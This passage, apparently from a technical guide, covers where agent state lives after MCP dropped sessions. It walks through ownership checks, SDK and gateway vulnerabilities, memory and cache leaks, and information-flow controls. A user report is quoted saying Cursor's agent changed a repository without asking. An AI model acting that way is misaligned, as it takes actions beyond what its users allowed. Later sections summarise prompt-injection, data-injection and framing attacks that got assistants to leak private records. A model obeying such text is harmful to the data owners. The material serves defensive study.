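Some data doesn't need to be in the session store. For example, one tool might set the region, and a second might then search whichever region the agent set last. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, argues that a value like this is really a missing argument. The search call would contain no region, so the gateway rule couldn't check the call's region against Mara's token. If two searches ran at once, setting the region for one could also change it for the other. Passing the region with every search avoids both problems.

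For everything else, Madabhushi's test is to ask what happens if the server loses the data. Mara's rows can stay in the session store, because the agent can search again. A half-finished order belongs in permanent storage, because losing it could make the final order wrong.

### From creation to deletion

Mara's rows go through five stages:

1. The server creates an entry. It generates a random handle and saves the rows with their owner, the search that produced them and an expiry time, which is 12:30 for a search at noon.
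2. The agent reads the entry by passing the handle to another tool, such as one that sorts customers by the amount they owe.
3. The agent updates the entry, perhaps to remove customers who have since paid.
4. The entry expires at 12:30, and the server stops returning it.
5. The server deletes the data, either in a regular clean-up or earlier if the agent calls a tool for that purpose.

An update can accidentally extend the life of old data. If the agent saves a sorted copy of the rows at 12:25 and the copy gets a new 30-minute expiry, the same customer data lasts until 12:55. The copy should keep the original expiry time.

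Expired data may also stay on disk until the next clean-up. The server no longer returns it, but an administrator or attacker with access to the disk can still read it.

Alexander recommends a tool for early deletion, but the model may not call it, so deletion has to rely mainly on the time limit. A deletion can also fail without the client being notified. agentgateway's documentation describes session deletion as "best effort". If the gateway can't close a session on the server behind it, the client still gets a reply meaning "accepted", and the session stays open until that server's own idle limit. Even a successful deletion doesn't remove the rows from the model's context, or from long-term memory, caches and logs.

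### Why MCP dropped its sessions

Until July 2026, MCP had its own sessions. A server that used them replied to the client's first request with a session ID. The client sent this ID in a header with every later request, and the server used it to find whatever it had saved for that client.

The 28 July release removed both the sessions and the header (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls now returns a handle from one tool, and the agent passes it to the next tool as an ordinary argument. Mara's search might return the handle `res_8f3kq2`, which the model would include in its call to the sorting tool.

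Alexander, who proposed the change, points out that applications never agreed on how long a session lasted. This would have made Mara's stored rows unreliable:

- ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so the rows would have been gone before the next call.
- Most desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user closed them, so every conversation in that time would have shared the rows.
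- Web applications typically started a new session when a page loaded, so refreshing the page would have lost the rows.

A session also provided only one instance of each resource. In Alexander's example, several agents researching products for a single order need to share a shopping cart, but each needs its own browser. Agents in the same session have to share the browser too, and putting them in separate sessions stops them from sharing the cart. With handles, all the agents can receive the same cart handle while each creates its own browser.

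### What the change simplifies

Companies often run several copies of a server to handle more traffic. If a server with two copies keeps its sessions in memory and requests alternate between them, half of the later requests reach the copy that doesn't have the session. Companies therefore had to route each client to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared session store. Model Context Protocol says that under the new version, any copy can handle any request without shared storage.

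That applies to the protocol's own data, not the application's. If one copy of the customer server keeps Mara's rows in its own memory, another copy can't use the handle to find them, so the copies still need a shared store.

In *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, Vaswani (2026) converted a small server to that version of MCP. The server no longer needed the code that generated session IDs, looked up connections and cleaned them up.

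Few of the open-source MCP servers surveyed for Alexander's proposal had much to convert. A language model classified a random sample of 1,000. In 90% of them, the application never referred to the session ID, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. The survey didn't cover companies' internal servers, which may differ.

Vaswani says the change doesn't break existing deployments, while the release candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) warns of breaking changes. The two sources count different things as breaking. The new software kits can answer older clients but don't recreate the old sessions for them. A company whose older clients depend on sessions has to run the old server code alongside the new, so faults in session handling still matter.

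### What the change leaves to developers

MCP doesn't define handles. A handle is just text in one tool's result and then in another tool's arguments, so MCP can't check who owns it or delete the data behind it. Each developer has to write code to do both.

Developers also have to help the model use handles properly. Alexander suggests putting the lifetime in the tool's description, such as "results expire after 30 minutes", because the model doesn't receive a policy that appears only in the server's documentation. Applications often summarise long conversations to save space, and if the summary leaves out the handle, the model can no longer reach the data. A tool that lists the user's own entries lets the model find the handle again. Madabhushi recommends also giving each entry a readable name, so the model can choose between "Overdue customers" and "New customers" instead of two random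 strings.

Handles appear in more places than session IDs did, including chat histories, instructions to other agents and text that people copy. This helps when Mara reopens a conversation on another device, because her agent still has the handle. But if she sends the conversation to Jon, he has the handle too.

A server can also avoid storing some data by sending it to the client. Suppose the email tool needs Mara to confirm that it should write to Jon. The server can pack its progress into a string called the request state, which the client returns with her answer. The client could alter this string, so Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* advises developers to treat it as untrusted. They should sign it, tie it to the user and the original request, and give it an expiry time.

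The official TypeScript kit includes a helper that signs the request state string but doesn't encrypt it, so the client can read the contents. The sample string in the release candidate announcement decodes to a step number and a list of three files. Customer records therefore shouldn't go into an unencrypted request state. The server also can't delete the string after sending it.

### Checking who owns a handle

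Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, servers "MUST NOT treat possession of a state handle as authentication". A server with access control has to verify the token on every request. The guidance also recommends random handles that expire, and storage keys that combine the user's ID with the handle. The ID has to come from the verified token, because a client could supply another user's ID.

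A read that follows this guidance could look like this:

```
function read_entry(token, handle):
    claims = verify(token)      # signature, issuer, audience, expiry
    if claims are invalid:
        return error("sign in again")

    user_id = claims.sub        # never from the tool call
    key = user_id + ":" + handle
    entry = store.get(key)

    if entry is missing or entry.owner != user_id:
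        return error("not found or unavailable")

    if now() >= entry.expires_at:
        store.delete(key)
        return error("expired, please search again")

    if policy(user_id, claims.act, "read", entry.source) != "allow":
        return error("not found or unavailable")

    return entry.data
```

If Jon's agent presents Mara's handle, the server looks for an entry under Jon's ID and finds nothing. His agent gets the same error it would get for a handle that never existed. Madabhushi recommends this because a different error would reveal that the entry exists.

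Alexander, on the other hand, wants errors to mention expiry to prompt the model to search again. The code can do both because only an entry's owner can reach the expiry check. But after a clean-up has removed the entry, the owner also gets the general error.

The last check queries the policy decision point to find out whether Mara may still read the data through this agent. The query includes the agent (`claims.act`) because Mara may use several agents. Her calendar agent also acts for her, but it shouldn't be able to read customer records just because it has the handle.

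How much this check catches depends on what the store saved as the source of the data. If it saved only "search, region north", the check passes as long as Mara may search the north, even if one of her 400 customers has since moved to another analyst. The server could check every row instead. Or it could store only the customer IDs and fetch the rows from the database each time, which is slower but applies the current row filters.

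On servers without sign-in, anyone who has a handle can use it, because the server can't check who owns it. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. Trying every 128-bit combination at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, so a handle is much more likely to be leaked than guessed.

### Missing ownership checks in the official kits

Some of MCP's official SDKs lacked this ownership check in their session code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the Python SDK looked up sessions by ID alone, so anyone with their own token and another user's session ID could send requests in that user's session. In one of the SDK's two web modes, they could also read the replies. The IDs were random, so an attacker first had to find one, for example in a log. The entry gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

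Version 1.27.2 of the kit ties each session to its creator and gives anyone else the same reply as for an unknown session. This can still fail when many people share an agent. If all the analysts in Mara's company use the same application, it may count as one OAuth client. Unless the server's token check also supplies the user's ID, the kit will then separate sessions by application but not by user, and a colleague who had Mara's session ID could use her session.

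OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) gives a severity rating of 7.6 to a similar fault in the Python kit's experimental support for long-running tasks. Any connected client could list other clients' tasks without first finding an ID, then read their results or cancel them. Version 1.27.2 fixed this too, and MCP's July release dropped the request for listing tasks because, without sessions, servers couldn't safely limit the list to one client. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) describes a related flaw in the Ruby kit, where an attacker with a session ID could intercept everything the server sent to the victim. Version 0.9.2 fixed it.

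### How long data remains after access ends

Suppose Mara moves to another department and loses her right to the northern customers. If neither the customer service nor the session store looks up her current permissions, the worst case is:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent gets a 10-minute token, and the company removes Mara's access immediately afterwards |
| 12:10 | Just before the token expires, the agent fetches the 400 rows, and the server stores them for 30 minutes |
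| 12:40 | The stored rows expire |

The longest delay is the lifetime of the token plus the storage time:

10 minutes + 30 minutes = 40 minutes

This assumes that Mara can still sign in, so her agent can get new tokens to read from the store. If the company had disabled her account, her last token would expire at 12:10. A store that verifies tokens would stop returning the rows then, although they would remain in storage until 12:40.

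Many stores restart the time limit whenever someone uses an entry, so that people don't lose data they are working with. This removes the 40-minute bound, because rows that Mara's agent reads every 20 minutes never expire. AWS uses this kind of limit for the gateway sessions that track an agent's earlier calls. These sessions end 24 hours after the last activity. They can't be closed sooner and have no maximum age, so a session that an agent uses every day can continue indefinitely. A company can restore a bound by also setting a maximum age that use doesn't extend.

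Checking permissions again on each read shortens the delay. These are the longest times that Mara's agent could still get the rows after she lost access:

| Rule | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Rows expire after 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Each read restarts the 30 minutes | No limit |
| Each read restarts the 30 minutes, up to a maximum age of 8 hours | 8 hours 10 minutes |
| The store checks permissions on each read | 10 minutes |
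| The store and the customer service both check, using permissions up to 1 minute old | 1 minute |

If only the store checks permissions, the delay is still 10 minutes, because the agent can use its old token to fetch the rows from the customer service again. If the store and the customer service both check, the delay depends on how current their permission data is. Each check requires another policy decision, which took between about 40 and 92 milliseconds in Shaw's tests.

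These limits apply only to new reads. Rows the agent read at 11:59 stay in its context unless the application removes them.

### A session that mixed two policies

A gateway can find the right session and still apply the wrong policy to it. Guan discovered such a fault in agentgateway, in sessions under the older version of MCP. Each session ID led to an open connection with a backend, meaning a server behind the gateway. Guan reproduced the fault with two routes, one to a sensitive server and one to a permissive server:

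1. The client opened a session on the sensitive route. Its policy denied all tool calls, but it didn't stop clients from opening sessions.
2. The client sent a tool call to the permissive route, with the session ID from the sensitive one.
3. The gateway applied the permissive route's policy, which allowed everything.
4. It then sent the call over the session's existing connection, to the sensitive server.

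The fault, which has a severity score of 8.1, affected gateways that used sessions and had several backends on different routes. Version 1.4.0 of agentgateway fixed it by saving the backend with each session and rejecting any request whose route leads to a different backend.

The repair ties a session to a backend. According to agentgateway's documentation, a client can still reuse the session on another route to the same backend, and the gateway then applies that route's policy. A company with a strict route and a permissive route to its customer server therefore has to control who can use the permissive one.

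### One user's credentials, available to the next

CVE-2026-29872 is a flaw in a GitHub agent from awesome-llm-apps, a public collection of sample LLM applications. Users gave the agent their access tokens for GitHub and a language model. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-29872 Detail*, the agent saved these tokens in environment variables, which are settings that apply to an entire running program. A single program served all the users, so one person's tokens remained available to later users, even those who hadn't signed in.

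An attacker could use the tokens to open private code repositories or run up charges on the victim's model account. GCVE's *CVE-2026-29872* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.2 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and notes that a working demonstration exists. It also includes a June forecast of about a 0.1% chance of real attacks in the following 30 days.

Programs that serve one person often store credentials in environment variables. The mistake was to keep doing this once the program had many users. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-29872* (2026) listed no fix from the developers. Its automatically generated advice is to give each session its own token storage or run a separate process for each user.

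### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

An older incident shows that a store can return the wrong person's data even when the program requests the right entry. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that they didn't have to query the main database for every request. They communicated with Redis over a pool of shared connections, using an open-source library. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes how a bug in that library mixed up the replies:

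1. A server requested one user's data over a shared connection.
2. The server cancelled the request after sending it but before collecting the reply.
3. The library put the connection back in the pool with the reply still waiting.
4. The next request on that connection, for a different user, received the first user's data.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and the second user got an error. But sometimes the type matched, and the server treated the data as the second user's own. The problem grew on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused many more cancelled requests.

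Some people could see the titles of other users' chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI believes very few of these details reached anyone, because users had to open a particular account page or a misdirected email to see them.

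OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and worked with the maintainers of Redis to fix the library. It also added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The comparison with `entry.owner` in the code above makes the same check. It is needed even though the key already contains the user's ID, because in this incident requests with correct keys got wrong replies. The comparison works only if the server saves the owner's ID inside each entry.

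### How strongly to separate users

Companies can separate users' data at several levels. With logical separation, all users share the same program and store, and the code uses keys and ownership checks to keep their data apart. This is cheap, but a single mistake in the code can expose every user's data.

A company can instead run a separate process for each user or session. The operating system then stops one process from reading another's memory. The processes still share that operating system, so a serious flaw in it could let an attacker move from one process to another. Virtual machines isolate sessions more strongly because each runs its own operating system, but they need more memory and take longer to start. If each session needed 200 megabytes, 500 analysts working at once would need 100 gigabytes.

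Confidential computing protects data from whoever runs the machine, such as a cloud provider. The processor encrypts the memory of a program or virtual machine so that the provider's software can't read it. The company can also ask the processor for signed evidence of which code is running before sending any data. But that code still works with unencrypted data, so the encryption doesn't stop it from giving Mara's rows to the wrong user.

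The three failures show how much difference each level would have made:

| Failure | Correct logical checks | Separate process or virtual machine per user | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway's mixed policies | Prevents it, by matching the session to its backend | Doesn't prevent it, because the client misuses its own session | Doesn't prevent it |
| CVE-2026-29872 | Prevents it, by storing tokens per session | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it |
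| ChatGPT in 2023 | Prevents it, by checking who owns each reply | Prevents it, if users don't share connections to Redis | Doesn't prevent it |

A correct logical check would have prevented each of the three, but the developers had left it out. Separate processes limit the damage from such an omission. They matter most for agents that run code the model has written, because that code can read anything its process can reach without calling `read_entry`. For a customer server that only sorts and returns rows, a shared program with tested ownership checks may be enough.

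## Copies in shared memory, caches and logs

At 12:30 the customer server deletes Mara's 400 rows from the session store. One of those rows showed that Hartley Foods, an invented customer, owes $48,000 and is 60 days late. By then, other parts of the system may hold copies of that fact, and deleting the session record removes none of them:

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What removes it |
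|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in long-term memory | Mara's later sessions, or every user of a shared memory | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Deleting the entry and anything derived from it |
| Cached answer listing her overdue customers | Anyone whose question matches hers, unless the cache separates users | Until its time limit passes | Expiry, or clearing the cache |
| The model server's cache | Nobody directly, but response times can reveal what it holds | About five minutes to 24 hours at commercial providers | Expiry, or newer entries that need the space |
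| Spreadsheet in the agent's sandbox | Any code that runs in the same sandbox | As long as the sandbox's disk | Deleting the file or the whole sandbox |
| Log of the search and its result | Administrators and security staff | The period the company has set | The log's own deletion schedule |

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* advises companies to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it. To do that, a company has to find every copy, which is easier if each one is labeled with the session it came from.

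### Long-term memory

Long-term memory is information that an agent saves for later sessions. Some systems save whole conversations, while others have a model extract facts or write summaries. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that deleting a conversation doesn't fully remove its contents if a summary, profile or cache still contains them.

A saved fact can also go out of date. If Hartley Foods pays tomorrow, a note that it owes $48,000 will be wrong. AAIF describes a 1,200-question test of this problem, in which later evidence undermined a saved memory without directly contradicting it. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

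Access control within a shared memory is difficult too. MemClaw, one such service, kept tenants apart in a live test by its developers. But a request that fetched a memory by its ID initially skipped a narrower check within each tenant. If Mara's whole company were one tenant, a fault like this could expose her northern customers' data to a colleague in the south. AAIF also describes GateMem, a benchmark that scores memory systems on usefulness, access control and forgetting. No system tested did well on all three.

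### How one user's request changes another's answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested what happens when several well-meaning users share an agent's memory. They used two research systems with different kinds of shared state:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital databases. It saves each question with the code that answered it, and retrieves similar entries as examples for later questions.
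- MURMUR simulates a team that uses the workplace chat service Slack. Everyone shares one conversation history, which the agent reads.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who asked for it. In one, a user wanted a count of a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". When a later user asked how often another patient had visited, the agent answered "nonzero" instead of 1. The researchers paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent could complete correctly without the convention, and ran each pair three times with GPT-4o.

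They also tested cleaning. Before the system saved an interaction, a model rewrote it to remove personal preferences and local rules, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest. These are the shares of later runs that a convention changed:

| Data | Shared state | Conventions | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | Questions and code | 11 | 60% | 41% |
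| eICU intensive care records | Questions and code | 14 | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | Conversation history | 9 | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well on conversations because removing the text removed the convention, but in EHRAgent the convention often survived in the saved code. For example, one user asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, and the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest. Cleaning removed the user's instruction but kept the code, so a later user who wanted the change from the first value to the last got the full range instead.

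Conventions that shaped a whole program, such as counting each patient once instead of counting every procedure, were the hardest to remove. Cleaning reduced their effect only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

On eICU, almost all the failures were wrong answers with no sign of an error. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures, which a user would at least notice.

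The rates don't show how often this happens in practice. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries during the test, and the agent retrieved four of them for each question, so it was very likely to retrieve the one with the convention. A company's memory might hold thousands of entries. The figures also come from two research systems and one older model, not from a survey of commercial products.

### Wrong reuse and disclosure

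Yang and colleagues measured wrong answers, not leaks of private data. Suppose Mara tells the agent to count customers as overdue only after 60 days. If the agent applies her rule to Jon's customers, Jon gets a wrong list but learns nothing about her customers. If the agent uses the shared memory to tell him that Hartley Foods owes $48,000, he gets data he isn't entitled to, even though the answer is correct.

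A company with a shared memory needs both a permission check on each memory and the cleaning step, because these failures need different remedies. The check can stop the disclosure, but it would probably let Mara's 60-day rule through because the rule contains no restricted data. The cleaning step would remove her rule, but it is designed to keep facts, so it could leave the debt in memory.

Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with its user, task and scope, and checking that it still applies before reusing it for someone else. They also suggest writing new code instead of copying old code, but they tested none of these ideas.

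### Cached answers

An answer cache saves finished answers so that the agent doesn't have to work out the same one twice. A semantic cache also matches questions that are merely similar. It converts each question into a vector, as a document search does, and returns a saved answer if the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ τ

Here q is the new question and qᵢ is a saved one. Suppose Mara asks, "Which of my customers are overdue?" and Jon later asks, "Which of my customers are late paying?" The questions are nearly the same, so the cache could return Mara's list to Jon, even though "my" refers to different people. The agent makes no tool call in that case, so neither the gateway nor the database's row filters can prevent this.

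The same thing can happen between companies that share a cache. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because Jon could use exactly the same words as Mara. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) adds that an attacker can plant a harmful answer in the cache, which then returns it to other users whose questions match.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes a direct fix, which is to require the same user u as well:

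uᵢ = u and sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ τ

The cache then finds fewer matches and stores near-identical answers for different users, so the company pays for more model calls and more storage. Some caches separate larger groups instead. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of reducing the cost of coding agents, describes a cache that separates workspaces, sets a time limit on answers and lets users mark sensitive prompts as "do not cache". This cache wouldn't separate Mara from Jon if they shared a workspace.

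Mara's access could change, so even a cache that only she uses needs a short time limit or a new permission check before each answer, as the session store does.

### What the model server's cache can reveal

A model server has a different kind of cache, often called a KV cache. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values for each token. The server can save these values and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text. The model still generates a new answer, so Jon can't receive Mara's answer from the cache, but his response starts sooner.

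*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that, with 2,119 tokens of repeated text, the response started after 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. Someone who sends a text and gets an unusually fast response can infer that another user recently sent the same text.

Guessing long unknown passages this way is impractical. vLLM, a widely used server program, matches text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and Addagada estimates that there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But if an application always uses the same wording around an account number, only the number is unknown. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possible values, and checking whether a particular account is in the cache takes a single request. The cached text can also include data the user never typed. In an example from NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache*, the application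 adds the date to each prompt, which could reveal when somebody made a request.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference was clearest with long texts, large models and lightly loaded servers. On busy servers, queueing hid it. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) also treats the timing signal as dependent on load.

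A November study weakens the case for relying on that noise. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) observed that when a server saves time on one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes sooner, so an attacker can learn about the cache by timing other requests they send. They scored the attack by how often the attacker correctly says "cached" minus how often they say it wrongly, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they replayed real traffic patterns at up to half of one server's capacity, a single test scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At high load the method failed because newer entries had pushed the target text out of the cache.

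Delaying only the request that used the cache doesn't help, because the requests behind it still finish early. Random delays would have to be at least about ten times the time saved to reduce the detection score to 0.1. CacheSolidarity lets users share text until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, but Sun and Xiao could still detect the first reuse with a score of about 0.98. They did not test any commercial service. They recommend a separate cache for each group that must not learn about the others.

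### Gateways that undo the separation

Commercial providers separate their caches by organisation, workspace or account. But a gateway that sends all users' requests through one account can undo this separation, because the provider then treats those users as one customer.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. All three shared caches between accounts when requests used the shared credentials of OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Every cross-account test at Groq found cached text, compared with 4.8% of those at OpenAI. At Fireworks, the evidence came from response times. The sharing disappeared when customers used their own provider keys.

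*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) tested five open-source gateways with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, one could detect another's cached text through any of the five. This didn't require timing the responses, because they include the number of tokens that came from the cache.

A company's own gateway can have the same weakness if it sends all its analysts' requests through one provider account. Fully separate caches would fix this but would slow responses somewhat. Pennas and colleagues found that their partly shared cache reused up to 70% more text than separate caches for each user and responded up to 30% faster.

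Much of the repeated text is harmless to share because an agent's instructions and tool descriptions are often the same for everyone. A company can share the cache for that part and separate users where private data begins. To separate them, it mixes a secret value for each user, called a salt, into the labels of the later cache entries. Sun and colleagues calculate that this would cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything. Addagada estimates that it would keep 93% of the time saved if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were the same for all users, but only 63% if 1,500 were. None of these figures was measured on a running service.

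### Keeping model caches as long-term memory

*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes keeping these caches for months as a personal assistant's memory. The assistant would save each session's full text and its cache. To answer a later question, it would reload the cache and add the question at the end, without processing the old text again.

The aim is to keep the details that summaries lose. Kfir and Kfir cite a comparison on 97 questions in which GPT-4o scored 92% when it read the whole history, while ChatGPT, using the same model with its own memory system, scored 58%.

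The caches would be much larger than the text. If a user produces 30,000 tokens a day and the model is Llama 3.1 8B, which needs 131,072 bytes per token, a year of caches takes up:

30,000 × 365 × 131,072 bytes ≈ 1.44 terabytes

The text alone would take about 49 megabytes. Kfir and Kfir have not yet measured how accurately the design answers questions.

This would turn a copy that normally disappears within a day into one that lasts for months. Deleting a whole session would be fairly simple, because each session has its own cache. Removing only the Hartley Foods debt could mean recomputing the session's cache, because the cached values for later text depend on the text before it. Kfir and Kfir caution that deleting a session doesn't guarantee compliance with the right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because copies derived from the session may also have to be deleted.

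### Files left in a sandbox

Agents often run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files. In *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues uploaded a file to ChatGPT's sandbox, deleted the chat and opened a new one. The file was still available, even from another device.

Both chats belonged to the same user, so the file hadn't reached a stranger. But the user might later ask ChatGPT to merge every file in the folder and then share the result, without realising it included the old file. Mara could send Jon her customer spreadsheet this way. A company can prevent this by giving each session its own sandbox and destroying the sandbox and its disk when the session ends.

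### Telling a leak from an invention

When a stranger's data seems to appear in a session, it may have leaked, or the model may have invented it (hallucination). In July 2026, a user called canardleteer described such a case in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a post on the support forum of Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent. The user was working in English on a Linux computer. Without a new message, the agent switched to a different project, wrote about it in Chinese and tried to open files in another person's folder on a Mac.

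Cursor's staff replied that the model had hallucinated and that no data had leaked. A second user then reported seeing other people's prompts and said the agent had changed code in an online repository without asking.

canardleteer posted the sequence of tool calls. It contained no web search, and the unfamiliar folder first appeared in a call the model wrote, not in an earlier result. The folder didn't exist on the user's computer, so the calls failed. This makes a local file or web page an unlikely source. But the model could have invented the folder's name, or it could have received it from Cursor's servers, perhaps in a summary of the wrong conversation. The tool calls can't settle this because they don't show everything in the model's context.

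The user also asked the model and got the answer that the details were too specific to be pure invention. This is weak evidence, because a model's account of where its text came from is unreliable. Cursor's staff pointed out that models can invent very specific names and paths, and opened a ticket, but the thread doesn't include a result.

A provenance record could settle such a dispute. For each request to the model, it would list every piece of text in the context, with its source, owner and session. If any of that text belonged to another user, there was a leak. If the record is complete and lists no such text, the model produced the details itself.

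As in the session store, the owner's ID has to come from the stored data, not from the request for that data. Otherwise the record would not show a mix-up like ChatGPT's in 2023.

### How long to keep the evidence

Cursor's staff asked both users to turn off privacy mode, which limits data sharing, and try to reproduce the problem. A rare mix-up may never recur, so the best evidence is what the system saved the first time. But a log of every prompt and result would also contain Mara's 400 rows. If the company kept the log for a year, the session store's 30-minute limit would do little to protect those rows.

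The company could instead keep two logs for different periods, such as these:

| Log | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | User, agent, session, time, and the IDs of the records in the context | 1 year |
| Full text | Prompts, tool results and answers, encrypted | 7 days |

The provenance log would show that Mara's session received the Hartley Foods record, but not the amount owed. It would still be sensitive, because it would show which customers she looked up and when. If somebody later changed a record, the log couldn't show what it contained when she looked it up.

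A digital fingerprint of each text, made with a secret key, would let an investigator check whether a disputed passage matched what the model had received, without the company having to keep the passage. However, even a small difference in wording would prevent a match. To find inexact matches, the investigator would need the full text, so the company should suspend deletion of a session's text as soon as someone reports a possible leak, although with these retention periods a report on the eighth day would be too late.

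## Limiting where data goes after a permitted read

Even if every control described so far works, Mara's agent is allowed both to read the records of her 60 overdue customers and to email Jon. If it pastes the records into an email to him, the gateway allows the call, and Jon receives 60 records that he couldn't have fetched himself.

Several agents can produce the same leak together. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each agent does its ordinary job, and the sales agent may have no indication that the report contains payroll data. To catch the leak, other software has to track where the figures came from.

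### Why an agent sends data to the wrong person

Prompt injection is one reason an agent may send data to the wrong place after a permitted read. A line hidden in a customer's account note might tell the agent to copy the customer list into its next email. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) also describes data injection, in which the planted text contains no instruction. For example, if a note gives a false email address for Jon, an agent looking for his address may use it.

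The model can also make this mistake without an attacker. Mara asked for a summary of overdue customers, and a useful one would normally include names and amounts. To leave them out, the model would need the information that Jon is not allowed to read these records, and would have to apply it while writing the email.

People who want the data can exploit this weakness without prompt injection. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied a personal assistant that holds one person's private records and deals with other people. A prompt told the model to check who was asking and get the owner's consent before it answered a request for information. Earlier attacks extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items. Three new ones did much better:

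- When the attacker presented the disclosure as joint work on a shared document, the assistant leaked 52.2% of the items.
- When the attacker asked it to correct a list, the entries it left alone revealed which ones were true, and 75.6% leaked.
- When the attacker put the request and the answer in different channels, 43.8% leaked.

The prompt's checks began only when the model recognised a request for information, and these attacks didn't look like one. Jon could cause the second kind of leak without meaning to. If he sends Mara's agent a list of ten companies and asks it to delete those that pay on time, the reply contains no customer records, but it reveals which companies pay late.

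### References in place of values

A system can give the model references to private values instead of the values themselves. Say the customer search finds that Hartley Foods owes $48,000. Trusted code stores the amount and gives the model the reference `<debt:17>`. The model can then write "Hartley Foods owes `<debt:17>`" in an email. Before the email goes out, trusted code checks the recipient and either fills in the amount or blocks the email. A state handle is also a reference, but an agent can often use it to read the underlying data.

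A prompt injection can still make the model put `<debt:17>` in the wrong email, but it can't make the model reveal an amount the model never received. The protection therefore depends on the code checking the recipient before it replaces the reference with the amount, because otherwise Jon would still get the amount.

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds references into a version of Android for agents. The model receives a placeholder that identifies the type of value, such as a payment card or home address. It can call a trusted vault to compare, validate, format or combine the hidden values, and the vault returns another placeholder if the result is still private. The vault can also put a value directly into an approved form field. Labels stay attached to each value when it is copied or changed, and the system checks them before the data leaves.

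The security evidence for AOHP is thin. Zhao and colleagues ran five checks on a payment app that they had built and annotated for the purpose, and all five passed. Agents had a higher average completion rate on general phone tasks with AOHP (75.6%) than with ordinary Android (54.4%), but Zhao and colleagues attribute that gain to interfaces designed for agents, so it doesn't measure how references affect an agent's work.

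*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) uses references mainly to hide local data from the company that runs the model. It might change the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` to `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with invented ones in the same format. Software on the user's side restores the real values when it runs a tool call.

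None of 852 planted credentials leaked in Xia and Park's tests, whereas simpler placeholders leaked 23.5%, often because a credential appeared in several pieces. The way the software hid values also had a large effect on the agents' work. These are the shares of 200 tasks that four models completed:

| Treatment of private values | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5–100% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5–100% |
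| Placeholders that name only the type | 20.5–38.5% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% |

The sessions were synthetic, and Xia and Park didn't test against a capable attacker who tried to work out the hidden values from the surrounding text. SlotGuard also doesn't stop a prompt injection from sending data out. If the model puts a placeholder in an email to Jon, the local software may restore the real value.

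### Approval before the model reads a value

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory from planted text. It treats only what the user typed or approved as trusted and keeps everything else, including tool results, behind references. A second model without tools can search the hidden text, but it gives the main model references rather than the text itself. Before a value is released, the user or a verifying model must approve it at a gate that displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

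Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the proofs for a single user in Lean 4, software that verifies every step:

- Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
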